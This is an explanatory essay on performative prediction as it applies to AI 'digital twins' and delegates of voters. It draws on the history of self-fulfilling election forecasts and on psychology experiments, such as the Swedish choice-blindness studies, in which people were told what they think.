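# Performative prediction and AI models of citizens' preferences

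## What a digital twin of a voter is, and how it can change the voter

A digital twin of a voter is an AI model that uses one citizen's data to predict how that citizen would answer political questions, including ones they have never been asked. Few people have the time and attention to read every bill, so most choose a party or candidate every few years and accept the whole bundle of policies that comes with that choice. A model that could predict a person's view of each policy would let them take part in far more decisions.

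Voters who see a prediction of their own opinion, or let the prediction stand in for their answer, may answer differently the next time. This is an example of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as high risk. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Operators usually respond to such shifts by retraining the model on newer data, but the old model has already influenced those data.

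### What goes into a twin

Some digital twins are built from very little information about the person. For the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used records from a website where 267 Brazilians chose between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election and gave their age, sex, education, location and political leaning. Each record became a short text, stating for instance that a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree in Rio de Janeiro prefers action against tax evasion to more privatisation. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned language models on the records of half the participants (adjusting part of the models' internal weights to fit those people's choices) and had them predict the choices of the other half. The models' only information about each person in the second half was the profile, so the predictions otherwise depended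 on other people's choices and the models' general training.

Other designs start from a conversation. Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps what seems worth recording in a free-text memory, which the user can read and edit (Low, Duys and colleagues, *Habermolt*, 2026). When a new topic comes up, the agent writes an opinion from that memory.

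### From predicting to acting

A digital twin that only predicts a voter's preferences may never affect a decision. A delegate is a twin that also acts for the voter, by stating opinions, ranking proposals or voting. The step from prediction to delegation is gradual. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, starts with an assistant that advises on candidates and ballot measures. It then describes a proxy that votes without consulting the person when their record makes their position clear, and asks them when it does not. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) goes further and describes a system in which every citizen would have an agent that votes on every piece of legislation, and would decide how much freedom to give it.

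Lavi's scheme is speculative, but people have already used milder delegates. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), an agent interviewed each of 746 people and then argued for that person in a discussion among agents about how to divide an AI safety budget. On Habermolt, agents join discussions on a schedule, writing opinions and ranking candidate statements while their users are away.

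A digital twin that acts for a voter should be judged by a different standard from one that only predicts what the voter would do. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a clone, which gives every possible reply with the same probability as the person would, from a representative, which need only lead the group to an equivalent outcome. Matching the person's replies is stricter than necessary in one respect, since a delegate can phrase an argument differently without affecting the decision. It is also not strict enough, because small mismatches that look harmless in single replies can compound over several rounds of discussion.

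Political theorists use "delegate" more strictly, to mean a representative who repeats what constituents want, while a trustee judges what would be good for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested both roles on simulated American voters. When language models predicted the votes, 59% of the profiles supported more immigration, compared with 92% when the models estimated which vote would serve each person best in the long run. The second figure was much closer to the models' own default position. Designers of voter twins mostly try to build delegates and score them by how well they match people's own answers, which wouldn't work for a trustee because it departs from those answers on purpose.

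### A definition with influence built in

The term "digital twin" comes from engineering. NASA planners began to use it around 2010 for a simulation that mirrors the life of one particular vehicle. The US National Academies, in *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), define a digital twin as a virtual model that imitates a natural, engineered or social system, is updated with data from its physical counterpart, can predict, and informs decisions of some value. The committee that wrote the report adapted this definition from an older aerospace one, adding a final sentence that makes the "bidirectional interaction between the virtual and the physical" central, because its hearings had shown that this needed to be explicit. Data flow from the counterpart to the model, and the model drives changes in the counterpart, either automatically or through a person's decisions.

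People build digital twins of aircraft engines so that they can act on what the model shows. When it detects wear, a mechanic replaces the part. Taken literally, the definition of a digital twin also requires a voter's twin to influence the voter. This is more awkward, since democratic procedures treat citizens' opinions as their input.

Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, tried to meet this definition for politicians. They split it into four requirements: relevant data that keep changing, feedback from the physical to the virtual, useful inferences, and feedback from the virtual to the physical. They use a database of more than three million posts by members of Congress, updated daily. A language model receives a member's name and a related earlier post, and writes new posts in that member's style. To meet the fourth requirement, they compute a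 "flip score" for each senator, which is high when the senator's model resembles that of a House member from the same party who broke with the party on the bill. Lobbyists, activists and constituents could use the score to decide whom to call.

So the influence would reach the senator through other people's telephone calls, and the senator need never see the model. The group showed that the score tracked actual defections on four bills, but not that anyone had used the score or that a senator had changed position because of it. The claim has softened accordingly, from the model "satisfies" the definition in the 2025 version to "moves towards satisfying" it in the version by Helm, Chen and colleagues (2026). They add that creating twins of less public people should require each person to opt in.

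Voting researchers use the term more loosely. The Brazilian models were trained once, on old records, and their output did not go back to the people in those records. A voter twin fits the full definition only if its output reaches the voter, or others who then act on the voter, and the voter's new answers are used to update it. The National Academies warn that such systems are harder to validate because the model keeps changing along with what it models, and that the coupling may itself cause instabilities.

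### One turn of the loop

Suppose a city asks residents about longer library hours. An operator has fitted a digital twin to one resident's earlier answers, and the twin predicts that the resident would approve. The resident reads this prediction in the app, or a delegate files the approval and the resident lets it stand. A month later, the city asks about bus services, and the resident answers with the earlier prediction somewhere in mind. The operator then retrains the twin on a record that includes this answer, which the old twin's prediction may have influenced.

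A delegate can also influence its own training data without changing anybody's mind. If the operator counts every draft that the voter leaves unedited as the voter's own answer, the next version of the twin learns partly from the previous version's output. The voter's recorded preferences may then change even though their actual preferences have not.

A digital twin can influence voters in several ways, most directly by telling them what their views are. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that people who come to believe an AI's version of their preferences lose their own convictions, and that the resulting feedback pushes them towards more extreme positions. This is a conjecture about political proxies, but psychologists have long run experiments in which they tell participants what the participants' own views are.

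A voter can accept a draft or a default without finding the prediction behind it convincing, because correcting it takes effort and leaving it alone takes none. After letting a position go out under their name, the voter may later give answers that match it, or may never form another.

A digital twin can also change a voter more slowly, through loss of practice. Citizens who trust their twins to act as they would may stop caring to understand what they are voting for, which Gudiño-Rosero calls "political deskilling". According to the argument in AI Frontiers, education, discussion and debate create political preferences. If so, a voter who delegates for years may have no settled opinion left for the twin to predict, and may therefore be more willing to accept whatever it offers.

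A user of Habermolt may also change their mind after reading the group's winning statement or a summary of what their agent contributed. Low and colleagues point out that this would not necessarily be a fault, since a central argument for deliberation is that it changes preferences through reasoned exchange. They worry about how to attribute the change, because the user may equally have been influenced by something they read elsewhere or by the passage of time.

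The experiment by Anthis and colleagues shows that it is hard to attribute a change in people's preferences to an AI delegate, even under controlled conditions. Participants divided a budget among four priorities before and after each process. Their own allocations moved by 13.9 percentage points on average when an agent represented them, and by 15.4 points when they joined the discussion themselves. We don't know how much of the 13.9 points came from being represented, because people who divide a budget twice seldom give identical numbers, and the study compared these processes only with each other and with a third AI process, not with a period in which people did nothing. The 1.5-point difference is still good evidence that direct discussion moves people more.

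### Squared error, calibration and the unaided answer

In an example adapted from a coin-tossing one in Perdomo and colleagues, an imaginary voter without outside influence approves 70% of proposals to expand public services and 30% of proposals to cut them. Nothing else about a proposal affects the decision, so each decision on an expansion is like tossing a coin that lands on "approve" seven times in ten.

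Squared error measures how far a prediction falls from what happens. It is the square of the difference between the predicted probability of approval and the outcome, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. Suppose a voter approves 70% of expansions. A twin that gives every expansion a 70% chance of approval has an error of 0.09 when the voter approves and 0.49 when the voter rejects, for an average of 0.21. A twin that gives 90% has a higher average, 0.25, because its error is 0.81 whenever the voter rejects. No prediction has a lower average error than 70% here, and the remaining 0.21 comes from the voter's own unpredictability.

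A twin is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the voter should approve about 70% of the proposals to which the twin gives a 70% chance of approval. But a calibrated twin can still be useless. If expansions and cuts come up equally often, the example voter approves half of all proposals, so a twin that answers "50%" to every proposal is perfectly calibrated, even though it has an error of 0.25 and can't distinguish the proposals the voter would approve from the ones the voter would reject.

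Both measures compare the prediction with an answer. Once a twin is in use, that can be either the unaided answer, which the voter would have given without seeing or relying on the twin, or the answer the voter actually gives. *Performative Power* (2022) similarly distinguishes a model's loss before deployment from its loss after deployment. The operator's records contain only the answers voters actually give. Once a voter has seen the prediction for a question, nobody can observe their unaided answer to it.

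### Learned or changed?

Suppose the twin has a single adjustable number, θ, and predicts approval of 50% plus θ for expansions and 50% minus θ for cuts. Fitting the twin to the voter's unaided answers gives a θ of 20 percentage points, so it predicts 70% and 30%, which match those answers exactly. The voter then sees the predictions. The influence strength, ε, measures how far the voter's answers move for a given change in the model. If ε is 0.2, each percentage point between a prediction and 50% shifts the voter's approval rate by 0.2 points in the same direction. Both predictions are 20 points from 50%, so each approval rate shifts by 4 points, and the voter now approves 74% of expansions and 26% of cuts.

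This rule assumes that even a correct prediction shifts voters' views. That is plausible if the app turns a 70% chance into a plain "you would approve this". If people instead moved towards the exact percentage on the screen, a twin that was right at the start would not change their views. Experiments would have to show which rule is closer to the truth.

Under the first rule, the twin's average squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.194 even though it still predicts 70% and 30%, because a voter who approves 74% of expansions is easier to predict than one who approves 70%. Retraining the twin on the new answers moves its predictions to 74% and 26% and reduces its error on those answers only slightly further, to about 0.192. The retrained twin is a little worse than the original at predicting the voter's unaided answers. Its predictions will also influence the voter, and whether the process settles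 at a stable point, a model that retraining leaves unchanged, depends on the strength of that influence.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call the two sources of accuracy learning and steering. Learning fits the model more closely to people's current answers. Steering lowers the error by making people's answers easier to predict, and the example shows that this can happen without anyone intending it. If the error falls from 0.21 to 0.19, either could be the cause. The twin may have picked up a real detail, such as a preference for libraries over roads, or the voter may have shifted towards the prediction. The accuracy figure is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the twin has learned the voter or changed them, which is the central question about voter twins.

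## 1928 to 1982: Can a published election forecast still come true?

Economists and sociologists argued about predictions that change people's behaviour long before there were AI models of voters. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, published a book on economic forecasting. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would itself cause economic activity, and so change the outcome it predicted. He thought this problem affected predictions about the social world in general, but not predictions of natural events. He later described the book as a study of the "difficulties and virtual impossibilities of prediction", as quoted in MacTutor's biography *Oskar Morgenstern*.

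Morgenstern thought that forecasters would gain nothing by trying to allow for the public's reaction. He compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty can work this out and wait for him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all. A forecaster who adjusts a forecast has the same problem, because the public will react to the adjusted forecast instead.

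### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

People's reactions to a forecast can also make it come true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Merton described an imaginary solvent bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit doesn't depend on what astronomers predict. In a footnote, he called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that fails because it changes people's behaviour.

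Merton was mostly interested in racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. The excluded workers had few other jobs open to them, so many did break strikes, and the unionists took this as proof that they had been right. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, since Black strikebreakers had almost disappeared from industries where unions had admitted Black workers. Records from industries that still excluded them could not have shown this, because unionists there were still acting on the prediction.

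### The reply of 1954

Two papers published in 1954 answered Morgenstern. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and the social scientist Herbert Simon wrote about elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the people they concern never learn about, from public ones, which those people can react to. They asked whether a forecaster who could make a correct private prediction could also make a correct public one. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, explains why they thought the forecaster would know how people react. Anyone who can predict behaviour privately must already understand how people form expectations and act on them, and a published forecast is one more thing that shapes expectations.

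Simon considered two ways voters might react. In a bandwagon effect, voters move towards the candidate who is ahead in the forecast. In an underdog effect, they move towards the one who is behind.

Let P be the share of the vote that a forecaster publishes for a candidate, and let R(P) be the share the candidate then wins. The forecast comes true if R(P) = P. Because both shares lie between 0 and 1, the result cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1.

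If R is continuous, a tiny change in the forecast never causes a jump in the result. The gap between result and forecast, R(P) − P, is then continuous too. This gap is positive or zero when the forecast is 0 and negative or zero when the forecast is 1, so it must be exactly zero for some forecast from 0 to 1. That forecast equals its own result. Mathematicians call it a fixed point, and the argument is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

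For example, suppose that R(P) = 0.52 + 0.2(P − 0.5). The candidate wins 52% if the forecast is 50%, and each further point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the result through a bandwagon effect. If the forecaster publishes 52%, the candidate wins 52.4%. Publishing 52.4% is also wrong, because the candidate then wins 52.48%. But if the forecaster publishes 52.5%, the candidate wins exactly 52.5%. Holmes's regress therefore ends at 52.5%, the only forecast that comes true.

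### What the argument leaves out

The forecaster still has to find the right number. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) points out that the 1954 proofs show that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it efficiently. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), the forecaster would need to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast, so the right number might exist without anyone discovering it.

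Repeated correction does not always lead to a forecast that comes true. In the example, replacing each forecast with the result it would produce leads quickly to 52.5%. But with a strong underdog effect, publishing a forecast P near 50% might produce the result R(P) = 0.52 − 1.2(P − 0.5). Publishing 52% would then produce 49.6%, publishing 49.6% would produce about 52.5%, and publishing 52.5% would produce 49.0%. Each forecast misses by more than the last, although a forecast of about 50.9% would have come true. The 2020 theorem on retraining gives conditions under which repeated correction converges.

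An election may also have more than one correct forecast. Suppose a candidate wins 35% whenever the forecast is 40% or lower, and 65% whenever it is 60% or higher. Between those values, each extra point in the forecast adds 1.5 points to the result. This rule is continuous, and forecasts of 35%, 50% and 65% all come true. The candidate loses under the first and wins under the last, so the forecaster can choose the winner and still be perfectly accurate. The mathematics does not show which result would be better for the voters.

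Palacio-Vera finds something similar in groups where everybody does what they expect the others to do, as in a bank run. If people fully believe the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even where a correct private prediction is impossible. The forecast then coordinates people, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the forecaster understood them beforehand.

### Whole votes and sudden jumps

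In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon should not have used continuous variables, because votes are whole numbers. Harel illustrates this with a town of ten voters, where a candidate's share can be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, but not 25%. With only eleven possible results, R cannot pass smoothly through the values in between, so the theorem does not apply.

Aubert's objection is mathematically correct but makes little practical difference in a large electorate. Suppose a smooth curve describes how voters react to a forecast, and the actual result is the value on the curve rounded to the nearest whole vote. If the forecaster publishes the curve's fixed point, the result will be within half a vote of the forecast.

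Øfsti and Østerberg (1982), in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, also rejected Simon's use of the theorem. Harel credits them with pointing out that voters see rounded forecasts. A newspaper prints 42.8752% as 43%, so voters react to whole percentage points, and their reaction changes in steps. In the first example above, rounding makes the forecaster's job easier. Publishing 52% produces a result of 52.4%, and publishing 53% produces 52.6%, so both forecasts come true to the nearest percentage point.

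Large jumps in voters' response to a forecast are a more serious problem, because they don't shrink as the electorate grows. Suppose a candidate's supporters relax when a forecast gives their side at least half the vote, so that the candidate gets 48%, and rally when it gives them less, so that the candidate gets 52%. Every forecast is then wrong, and every forecast other than an exact tie also names the wrong winner. Henshel, a critic whom Harel discusses, found a comparable jump in shop prices, where retailers charge $39.99 because they believe many customers resist paying $40. Voters could well treat 50% the same way. Perdomo's 2025 result does not require continuity, but it lets the forecaster choose between forecasts at random. Economists found further limits once they allowed for uncertainty. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that even in otherwise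 well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

Aubert's other, philosophical objection was that pure mathematics can't establish facts about society, even facts about what is possible. He added that the proof was unnecessary because experience had already shown that published election forecasts can come true. The theorem can't establish whether real voters react smoothly, which requires evidence about voters. But Morgenstern had argued that people's reactions necessarily invalidate a forecast. A single consistent example is enough to refute that claim, and Simon and his contemporaries supplied a large family of such examples.

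Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997), and in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* the following year, the cosmologist John Barrow repeated that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". The best answer to this objection is probably to let R stand for the expected share of the vote. Each voter's choice is discrete, but the probability that they choose the candidate can change smoothly, and so can the average of those probabilities.

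Harel adds that people sometimes respond to a prediction by inventing something new. An engineer who hears that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, might devise a way to stop it. Nobody could have written down R beforehand, whatever variables they chose, because R would have had to include the invention. Similarly, a party that reads a disastrous forecast might find a new way to campaign.

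### How far polls and forecasts move voters

Researchers disagree on whether real voters follow the leader (a bandwagon effect) or help the loser (an underdog effect). *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) describes two natural experiments with opposite results. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical faults delayed some voters until after officials had announced the first results, and these voters showed a sizeable bandwagon effect and no underdog effect. In India, a ban on publishing polls took effect in different states at different times, and trailing parties had more support where voters could see polls.

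Studies disagree partly because the two effects can cancel out. If as many voters move away from the leader as towards it, the totals hardly change. Lammers and colleagues therefore followed individuals, asking 1,007 Polish voters about their intentions a month before the 2019 parliamentary election and about their actual votes afterwards. Voters who scored worse on a quiz about Polish politics were more likely to switch from a trailing party to a leading one, while those who cared more about equality were more likely to switch the other way. Polls were only one possible cause of the switching, because all these voters lived through the same campaign. But the group then varied expertise and fairness concerns directly in simulated elections in the United States and the European Union, and found the same effects.

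Besco (2016) used a survey experiment with a national sample of Americans to test how a candidate's standing in the polls affects support for that candidate. Partisans were less willing to support a candidate who was far behind, especially if they often talked to others about how they would vote.

Forecasts can also affect whether people vote. Many forecasters now publish a candidate's probability of winning, which is much further from 50% than the expected vote share in all but the closest races. Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes argued that such forecasts make a race look settled and keep people at home, particularly supporters of the candidate who is ahead. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, covers the dispute over their work. In data from the American National Election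 Studies, a long-running survey, Democrats and independents were unusually confident that one candidate would win the 2016 election decisively, and people with that confidence were less likely to report having voted. This is a correlation, and people who expect an easy win may differ from others in other ways.

The researchers also ran an experiment. The forecaster Nate Silver replied that it contradicted their theory, because people who saw probabilistic forecasts were less confident about the result than the forecasts justified. His objection doesn't settle the matter, because those people could still have been more confident than if they had seen an ordinary poll.

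Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, cites David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra for the view that public forecasts have mixed effects, which depend on context and are often overstated. Nechepurenko expects donors, party leaders and journalists to react more than ordinary voters. For instance, after Joe Biden's debate in June 2024, betting odds that he would withdraw rose from about 19% to roughly 50% by the next day, and party leaders were then reacting partly to the odds themselves. There is no evidence that the odds caused his withdrawal.

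Simon's correction is therefore hard to use. The Brazilian result suggests that R slopes upwards and the Indian result suggests that it slopes downwards, so a pollster would not know which way to adjust. But the adjustment may not matter much. In the example with a 0.2-point bandwagon effect, ignoring the reaction causes an error of 0.4 points, whereas a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points.

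### One number for everyone, or one for each voter

A poll gives everybody the same number about the whole electorate, whereas a digital twin gives each voter information about themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly distinguish the single economic forecasts of the 1950s from the individual predictions of machine learning models.

Individual predictions can influence voters without any effect showing in the total vote. Suppose half of a city's residents would each approve a proposal with a probability of 70%, and the other half with a probability of 30%. If their twins' predictions change these probabilities to 74% and 26%, every resident has been influenced, but expected approval across the city is still 50%.

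Aubert's objection is also much stronger when the forecast is about one person. A large electorate can come very close to any predicted share, but one person answering one question can only approve or reject. A voter who enjoys proving an app wrong will reject a proposal if the app displays "you would approve" and approve it if the app displays "you would reject", so neither prediction can come true.

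Most voters probably don't want to prove their twins wrong, and may be more inclined to believe them. Research on polls can't show how strong that inclination is, because the bandwagon effect involves following other people rather than accepting a claim about one's own opinions.

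## 1980 to 2026: Experiments on people who are told what they think

Psychologists have tested how people respond to claims about themselves, and their results give a rough idea of how strongly a digital twin could influence its voter. Influence strength is positive if people move towards the claim and negative if they move away from it. In most of these experiments the claims were either false or made by the participants themselves, so the results don't carry over directly to an honest twin.

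### People who predict their own behaviour

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman published three experiments in which he asked students to predict what they would do. In one, he asked whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About half said they would. When students were actually asked to collect, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not.

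Predicting could also make people less willing to do something. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, give the figures for Sherman's other two experiments. When a caller asked students to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone, 68% agreed. Among students who had first predicted their response, 44% expected to agree and 42% did. Making a prediction also cut the share who would write an essay against their own opinion from 67% to 33%. All three experiments were small, with 36 to 91 students each, but in each one the students moved towards what they had predicted.

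The singing experiment shows that accuracy can be misleading. The students' predictions were within two percentage points of what they then did, but 24 points below what other students did when nobody had asked them to predict. 山口 (Yamaguchi) reanalysed Sherman's data in *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生* and calls this the self-generation of predictive validity. If stating an intention makes people act on it, a survey of intentions will look more accurate than it is. An operator could likewise overestimate a twin's accuracy by checking it only against the answers that voters give after seeing its predictions.

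*Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) then tested the technique on voting. On the evening before the 1984 US presidential election, the researchers telephoned 60 students at Ohio State University and asked 32 of them whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes. Turnout in this group was 23 to 25 percentage points higher than among the other 28, depending on how the researchers counted four students who said they had voted elsewhere. The difference was only just statistically significant. A similar experiment on voter registration, with 62 students, found an increase of about 10 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

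Later studies of more typical voters found much less of an effect. *The Self-Prophecy Effect* (Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues, 1988) reported none in Seattle's 1986 general election, but about 87% of the people interviewed voted anyway, which left little room for an increase. In a quieter primary the following year, turnout rose clearly only among people who had voted in three of the previous five elections. The researchers had not expected this pattern, so it needed a fresh test.

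Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the experiment with a larger and more representative group. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes the design in its summary, *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*. Before a presidential primary in March 2000, interviewers telephoned voters in a New England town, who were randomly assigned to be asked whether they would vote, their reason for voting, both or neither. The 1987 study had asked for a prediction and a reason together, so it couldn't separate their effects. Neither question had a detectable effect on turnout in the new experiment, even among people with a moderate voting record.

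Asking people what they intend or expect to do seems to have a small average effect across many kinds of behaviour. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found that such questions raised the behaviour by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was larger among students, and for behaviour that was easy or socially desirable. However, in a commentary on that review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) note that their own review reached a different conclusion, and consider the case for using the technique in public health limited.

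Hardly any of these studies followed people for long. One that did, included in Spangenberg and Greenwald's review, involved 95 health club members who had stopped attending. Over the next six months, those who had predicted whether they would go averaged about ten visits, compared with five for the others, although this difference too was only just significant.

The review also describes a study in which a university asked its graduates whether they would donate. The question had no effect on how many later pledged money. The researchers suspected that graduates saw the question as an attempt to manipulate them, because the person asking clearly worked for the university. Voters might be similarly wary of a voter twin if its operator had a stake in their answers.

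### Predicted ratings

People in Sherman's experiments made the predictions themselves. Recommender systems are closer to a twin because software predicts the user's taste. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, asked users of the film website MovieLens to rate films while showing them predicted ratings, some of which the researchers had raised or lowered. Users tended to rate towards the prediction shown, whether or not it was accurate. They were also less satisfied with the system when its predictions were false, even though they did not know about the manipulation.

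Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments. Participants who saw a high predicted rating before watching a television programme rated it higher afterwards than those who saw a low one. The effect was weaker when participants had reason to think the system unreliable. It grew with the size of the alteration to the predicted rating, as it would if the strength of influence were constant.

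Both studies suggest that software predictions of taste have a positive influence strength. But they measured ratings immediately, and a person who gives a film four stars instead of three has little at stake. Many people also have no exact rating in mind and may use the number on the screen as a starting point, whereas their views about politics may be firmer.

### Altered answers in Sweden

Researchers at Lund University have tested this with a method borrowed from card magic. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes how it began. In 2005 Petter Johansson and others showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter then secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked the participant why they had chosen it. Most people did not object, and explained why they had preferred a face they had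 not chosen. The researchers called this choice blindness. Almost all the participants had said they would notice such a switch.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, applied the method to politics shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election. They recruited 162 volunteers in Malmö and Lund who still intended to vote. Participants marked on a scale how certain they were to support the left-wing or right-wing coalition, then rated their agreement with 12 statements on which the two sides disagreed. One statement was that petrol taxes should rise.

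In the main group of 113 people, the experimenter watched each participant fill in the form and secretly prepared a second set of answers that favoured the other coalition. While taking the form back, the experimenter stuck this sheet over the original. The new sheet changed an average of 6.8 of the 12 answers. The experimenter then asked each participant to explain roughly four of the altered answers, and participants corrected 22% of these. People who made a correction blamed their own carelessness in filling in the form, and only one person suspected the researchers.

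Next, the experimenter and the participant added up the answers to see which coalition they favoured. For 92% of participants, the total contradicted the voting intention they had stated at the start (or, if they were undecided, their original answers). All of them accepted the total as their own. When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved towards the false total by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale.

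Hall and colleagues report that 48% of the group were willing to consider changing sides, whereas polls at the time put at most 10% of voters in that category. This comparison overstates the effect, because the 48% includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment and 6% who started undecided and then picked a side. About 29% left the side they had started on, mostly to become undecided, and 10% of the group switched to the other coalition. That is still a large change for a conversation about a questionnaire. But the researchers measured it within minutes and then revealed the trick, so they could not tell whether it would have lasted.

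### What was left after a week

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) delayed telling participants that their answers had been altered, so that they could test whether any change in attitude lasted. They recruited people on the Lund University campus, and 140 completed the first experiment. Participants marked their agreement with 12 policy statements on a tablet. They then went through four of their answers with the experimenter, two of which the tablet had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read out each answer and say what it meant. The other half also had to explain why they held the view. All participants rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. A second experiment, with 232 people, repeated the procedure.

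Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. When they accepted an altered answer, their later ratings moved a long way towards it. A few minutes later, about 70% of these ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from the original. After a week, the figure was 41% in the first experiment and 47% in the second. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, since 12% to 17% of unaltered ratings also changed sides after a week.

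Strandberg and colleagues emphasise the role of giving reasons. Combining both experiments, they estimate that after a week, accepted answers were still about 10 points from the original if participants had only read them out, and about 20 points away if they had also explained them. People who defend a position they believe is their own may be convinced by their own arguments.

But this comparison covers only the answers that participants accepted, and asking for reasons also affected which answers they accepted. In both experiments, participants who were asked for reasons corrected about 10 percentage points more of the altered answers. Across all the altered answers, corrected or not, asking for reasons made no statistically significant difference to later attitudes. An app that asks voters to justify a predicted opinion might therefore help some of them notice that the prediction is wrong,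 while convincing others that it is right.

Participants had also been less confident in the original answers whose altered versions they accepted than in those they corrected, and may have been more likely to change the less confident answers even without the alterations. The fairest comparison is between all the altered answers and all the unaltered ones, because the tablet chose at random which to alter. A few minutes after the conversation, the alterations had moved ratings by 12 to 13 points. After a week, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

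### An estimate of influence strength

These figures allow a rough estimate of influence strength. The original answers were on average about 25 points from the middle of the scale, and the tablet moved them to about 25 points on the other side. So participants saw an answer roughly 50 points away from their own. A shift of 12 to 13 points a few minutes later gives an influence strength of about 0.25. The 5 to 7 points that remained after a week give about 0.1 to 0.15.

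If the same ratio held for a twin, its smaller mistakes would have small effects. Suppose a voter would rate a proposal at 70 out of 100 and the twin predicts 60. With an influence strength of 0.1, the voter's later rating would be 69. But nobody has shown that the ratio is constant. All the alterations in these experiments were large enough to turn agreement into disagreement, and people may notice large errors more easily than small ones.

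Strandberg and colleagues also showed each participant two of their real answers, unaltered. The results bear on whether even a correct prediction shifts people's views, as the earlier worked example assumed, or whether people move only towards the exact figure they see. Ratings of these statements moved by about one point within minutes and about two after a week, slightly towards the middle of the scale. Seeing their own views confirmed did not make people more extreme, and having to explain those views made no difference.

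The 47 people in the 2013 study's control group also went through their answers and saw which coalition the answers favoured, but these were their real answers. Their voting intentions moved towards that coalition by only 1.7 points on average, which is too small to distinguish from no change in a group of this size.

Both results suggest that people move only towards the exact figure, in which case a twin would influence them only through its errors. But participants saw the exact position of their own mark on a scale, so the Swedish experiments did not test what happens when an app leaves out the percentage and presents its prediction as more certain than it is.

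### New York and Buenos Aires

In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) used the method in the United States in the weeks before the 2016 presidential election. Participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and courage. This time the researchers moved the answers towards the middle, so that participants appeared more open-minded than their original answers had suggested.

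In New York, where the final sample was 122 people, participants corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed. Afterwards, 94% of those in the altered group justified their supposed open-mindedness. One man who had rated Clinton as far more experienced explained that Trump was experienced too, as a successful businessman. In an online version with 498 people, participants corrected 41% of the alterations. Clinton and Trump supporters corrected them at nearly the same rate.

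The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap between 12% and 41%. One is that people know software can go wrong, but don't expect a mark on paper to change by itself. Somebody who sees an unexpected answer in their own pen has to conclude that they either hold that view or made a strange mistake, while somebody who sees one on a screen can easily blame a bug. This explanation is encouraging for voter twins, because voters will see their predictions on a screen and know that software produced them.

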